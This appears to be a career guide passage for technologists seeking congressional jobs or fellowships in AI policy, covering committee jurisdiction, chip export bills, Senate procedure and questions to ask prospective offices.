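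Fellows who finish in December 2026 have good timing, especially if they work for Democrats. Those who start in January 2027 will finish between elections, when fewer offices are hiring, so they will depend more on a vacancy in their host office. The TechCongress cohort that starts in January 2028 will finish weeks after the 2028 election, during the next hiring season. Someone who can wait a year and cares most about getting a staff job may want to consider that cohort, though nobody knows yet which party will be hiring then.

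### Questions about the member's plans and future vacancies

- **When does the member's term end, and is the member considering another office?** Staff may not know, or may not be free to answer. Local news and public campaign finance reports can help. Worry if the member has stopped raising money or has started travelling around the whole state.
- **Who would host me if the member left halfway through?** Fellows should put this to the fellowship programme as well as the office. Paid staff should ask how long their salary would continue.
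- **For a committee job, who will lead our side in January 2027, and has that person approved this post?** An offer from a staff director who may be replaced is less secure than it looks.
- **Where did the last two people in this job go?** A promotion or a better job elsewhere in Congress is a good sign. If both left within months and nobody wants to say why, try to speak to one of them.
- **Do you expect a vacancy when my fellowship ends, and what would it pay?** An honest office will not promise a job a year ahead. It can say whether it has hired a fellow before, whether it has a free slot and when it will know. If a conversion matters, agree to discuss it again in September, early enough to apply elsewhere.

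## Judging how much influence an office has over AI legislation

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours expects a congressional job to have more impact in the Senate than in the House, on a committee than in a personal office, and with the majority party than with the minority, other things equal.

An office's influence over AI legislation depends mostly on its power to move or stop a bill. A senator has one of 100 votes, compared with one of 435 for a House member, and can slow a bill alone. Committees decide which bills go forward, and the majority party decides what comes up for a vote. 80,000 Hours cites the journalist Robert Kaiser's observation that committee staff can shape the substance of a law more than the committee's members do.

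The guide adds that the qualifier "other things equal" is important. An influential member can have more influence than an entire committee, and a very effective representative can achieve more than some senators. The rule also doesn't weight its factors, so it cannot settle a choice between a House committee's majority staff and a senator's personal office.

One of 2026's most ambitious AI bills came from the kind of office that the rule ranks last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names its sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat then in the House minority. Trahan's personal office also hosted a TechCongress fellow that year.

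### Six checks for a particular policy

A candidate can get a better answer than the rule gives by starting from the policy they want to work on.

1. Name the policy. "AI safety" is too broad, but "stop sales of advanced AI chips to China" is specific enough.
2. Find the agency that would carry it out.
3. Find the committees with jurisdiction over that agency in each chamber.
4. Check whether the member sits on one of them, and how senior the member is.
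5. Check which party will control the chamber during the job.
6. Find a bill that could carry the measure. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so this is usually a must-pass bill.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, publishes a short guide to the committees that can help with the third check. The table uses the guide's May 2026 edition and lists each committee's Republican chair, then its senior Democrat.

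| Policy | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Foreign Affairs (Brian Mast; Gregory Meeks) | Banking (Tim Scott; Elizabeth Warren) |
| AI standards and testing | Science (Brian Babin; Zoe Lofgren) | Commerce (Ted Cruz; Maria Cantwell) |
| Consumer protection | Energy and Commerce (Brett Guthrie; Frank Pallone) | Commerce (Ted Cruz; Maria Cantwell) |
| Courts and the Justice Department | Judiciary (Jim Jordan; Jamie Raskin) | Judiciary (Chuck Grassley; Dick Durbin) |
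| Military AI | Armed Services (Mike Rogers; Adam Smith) | Armed Services (Roger Wicker; Jack Reed) |

### Chip export controls

The Senate Banking Committee oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that decides which chips companies may sell abroad. A newcomer who wants to work on chip exports could mistakenly choose Senate Commerce, because the bureau is in that department, or Senate Foreign Relations, because its House counterpart, Foreign Affairs, oversees the bureau.

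The annual defence bill is the obvious vehicle for AI legislation, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But getting a measure into one chamber's version doesn't guarantee that it becomes law. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that included Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The chip company Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill. Three priorities of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, did become law in that bill, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2025).

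Banks tried again in 2026, and by mid-July he had put a new measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Lawmakers were by then trying to add three chip measures in all, which drew a protest from Beijing (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

House and Senate leaders agreed to include the chip measures in the defence bill, but they still needed approval from Scott, who chairs the committee that covers export controls. On 3 December he became the last lawmaker to approve the addition, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Although the Armed Services Committees write the defence bill, Scott could have held up the chip measures.

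On this issue, Scott's committee staff probably had more influence than the staff of most other senators. Banks's personal office mattered too, because he wrote the main measure and sits on Armed Services and Banking. A chip specialist would have had much less to gain from working for a senator on neither committee than from working for a senior member of House Foreign Affairs.

### AI standards and testing

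The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Senate Commerce and House Science oversee NIST, and both have approved bills to write a federal AI testing body into law. The House committee does much of this work through its Research and Technology Subcommittee, which Obernolte chaired in 2026.

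The relevant committee depends on the kind of testing. A bill that funds voluntary tests at NIST belongs with Commerce and Science. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Senate's homeland security committee has handled a bill requiring developers to evaluate models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. Senate Judiciary has worked on a plan to license the most sophisticated systems. A staffer drafting a testing bill can therefore influence which committee receives it by choosing which agency would do the testing.

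The defence bill can also include testing measures, particularly for military systems. If the law already allows the tests but they lack funding, the relevant bill is the yearly spending bill that funds the Commerce Department. A member of the appropriations subcommittee for that department may then be more useful than a member of Senate Commerce or House Science.

### Procedures that give staff more or less leverage

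The Speaker can refer a House bill to several committees if it falls within their jurisdictions. The Senate usually refers a bill to the one committee that covers its main subject. For example, The Lobby News' *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025) shows that a proposed ban on licences to sell advanced chips to foreign adversaries went only to Senate Banking. More members can therefore influence a broad AI bill in the House, but its sponsor's staff have more committees to satisfy.

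**Amendments.** Before most major House votes, the Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer. The majority party customarily holds nine of the committee's 13 seats and works closely with the Speaker. Even a well-written amendment from a House fellow may therefore never get a vote. Senators have more freedom to propose amendments on the floor, although the majority leader can often block votes on them.

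**Holds.** The Senate passes many less contentious bills by asking whether any senator objects. A senator who plans to object can place a hold, and the majority leader must then either use scarce floor time on the bill or set it aside. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) traces a bill that would reward and protect people who report export violations. The bill waited at Senate Banking for 13 months, then cleared both the committee stage and the full Senate on 20 May 2026, a pattern typical of bills that nobody objects to. Much of the staff work on such a bill is finding out who might object and what would satisfy them. Senators can place holds even on bills from committees they don't sit on, so a technology staffer in any Senate office may have to advise at short notice on whether to place one.

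Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats, with 56 seats, will need at least four Republican votes in 2027. They are unlikely to change the rule soon, because Chuck Schumer defeated a leadership challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to adjust it (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). President Trump can also veto what Congress passes.

Together these rules make the choice of chamber matter more for Republicans than for Democrats in the next Congress. The House majority can pass a bill without minority votes, while Senate Democrats have to negotiate. A Republican technologist who wants to change AI bills should give extra weight to Senate offices, especially those of senators who sometimes vote with Democrats on technology.

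House committees have an advantage in investigations. Most House chairs can issue subpoenas alone, whereas the chairs of Senate Commerce, Banking and Judiciary generally need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee can also issue them alone. Committees may change these rules in January. Someone who wants to obtain documents from AI companies may do better on a House majority staff than in most Senate jobs.

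### The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Democrats could not filibuster this one. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214.

The committee's majority staff had the best chance to shape the ban because they worked on the text before most members saw it. Staff in other House offices had to find a short provision in a very long bill, and there was no chance of a separate floor vote to remove it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she had not known it contained the ban, which a technology staffer could have pointed out to her. The bill passed by one vote, so a few members who objected early could have demanded a change.

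Senate rules let members challenge parts of a budget bill that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired Senate Commerce, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. The narrower version tied about $500 million to states' agreement not to pass new AI regulations, according to 80,000 Hours. Majority committee staff had to draft a version that could survive a challenge, and minority staff could argue that it broke the rules.

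Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the Commerce Committee, negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz and then withdrew her support. With Cantwell's backing, she offered an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July, and the House later accepted the bill without the ban.

The episode supports the advice to favour the Senate, but the lopsided vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after the compromise collapsed. Blackburn also had an unusual opportunity, because senators can force votes on many amendments to a budget bill. On an ordinary bill, her staff might have had to rely on a hold.

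The idea soon returned in a December 2025 executive order, which set out to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding, and in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which included a three-year ban.

### Where the main federal bills stand

In September, Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. Few were close to becoming law. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found only one bill that Congress could plausibly pass before the election, a weak measure on AI's electricity costs.

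Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, is 269 pages long. It would require audits of leading AI companies twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, so Trahan's involvement did not win her party's support.

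| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the final defence bill |
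| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Reward and protect people who report export violations | Passed the Senate, waiting in the House |
| Great American AI Act | Audit leading AI companies and freeze state laws on AI development | Published as a draft in June, not enacted |

The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee, not the full Senate. Faisal reported on 4 December that negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Until both chambers pass it, the chip measures could still be dropped, as the GAIN AI Act was.

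Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to introduce them again. An office that promises a fellow work on "our AI bill" should be able to say whether the member plans to reintroduce it. Fellows who start in February or March should arrive before the committees write the next defence bill. A Horizon fellow who starts in the summer may miss that stage but could help with the final negotiations in the autumn.

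### Who will chair the committees in January 2027

Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers. In the Senate, the majority party chooses chairs mainly by seniority. Warren is the senior Democrat on Banking, and CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026) lists her among the incoming chairs. She supports all three chip measures, so the committee is unlikely to oppose them under Democratic control. Cantwell is the natural successor to Cruz at Commerce. At Judiciary, Durbin is retiring and Sheldon Whitehouse plans to take his place.

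Raskin is the likely chair of House Judiciary. Meeks, Lofgren and Pallone are next in line at Foreign Affairs, Science, and Energy and Commerce, but rank does not guarantee them the posts. House Democrats replaced several senior committee leaders in late 2024.

Party leadership posts can matter as much as committee posts. Brian Schatz, whose personal office hosts a 2026 fellow on AI governance, will become majority whip, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate. His staff will have unusually good information about which bills have the votes, and his office could have more influence over AI legislation than many committees.

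### Whether a technologist adds more in a small House office

The best argument against favouring the Senate is that a technologist may change more in an office that has no other expert. Suppose a House office would notice a flaw in an AI bill 10% of the time without a fellow and 40% of the time with one, while a Senate office with a specialist already on staff would go from 60% to 70%. The fellow adds 30 percentage points in the House and 10 in the Senate, so the Senate office would need three times as much influence over the bill to make up the difference.

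These numbers are invented, but candidates can make their own estimates. A senator may easily have three times as much influence over a bill as a representative with no relevant committee seat. If the representative chairs the subcommittee that will write the bill, the House office could be better on both counts. Greene's vote shows what an office can miss without a specialist, though a fellow busy with six other subjects might have missed the ban too.

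Research on permanent staff is relevant but does not settle the question. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a joint project of Vanderbilt University and the University of Virginia, scores members of Congress on the bills they sponsor. It counts how many bills at each of three levels of importance reach each of five stages, from introduction to law, and combines these 15 counts into a score that averages 1 in each chamber. Political scientists associated with the centre compared the scores with records of House staff and found that members with more experienced legislative staff tended to score higher.

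The finding does not prove that experienced staff cause the success, because effective members may also find it easier to keep good people. It also does not show what a fellow adds, because a new fellow brings technical knowledge but little experience of Congress, and does not appear in congressional pay records. The original score gave members no credit when their text became law inside someone else's bill, which is how the chip measures are moving.

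If the finding applies to fellows at all, it is a reason to choose an office with an experienced legislative director who can turn technical advice into a bill. An inexperienced House office may badly need a technologist but be unable to use one well.

### Questions about the office's AI work

- Which AI measure does the member most want to pass next year, and which committee would handle it? A good answer names both. If the office lists only bills it has introduced, ask what happened to them.
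- Which committee seats will the member have in January, and are they confirmed? A chip specialist may want to make acceptance depend on the answer.
- What was the last technology provision the office got into law, and which bill carried it? For a new member, ask instead what the legislative director achieved in a previous job.
- Which committee staff would I work with? An office with good relationships can give names, and a candidate can ask to speak to one of them.
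- Who already advises the member on AI? If nobody does, find out who would help with drafting and procedure. If somebody does, ask which decisions would be left to you.
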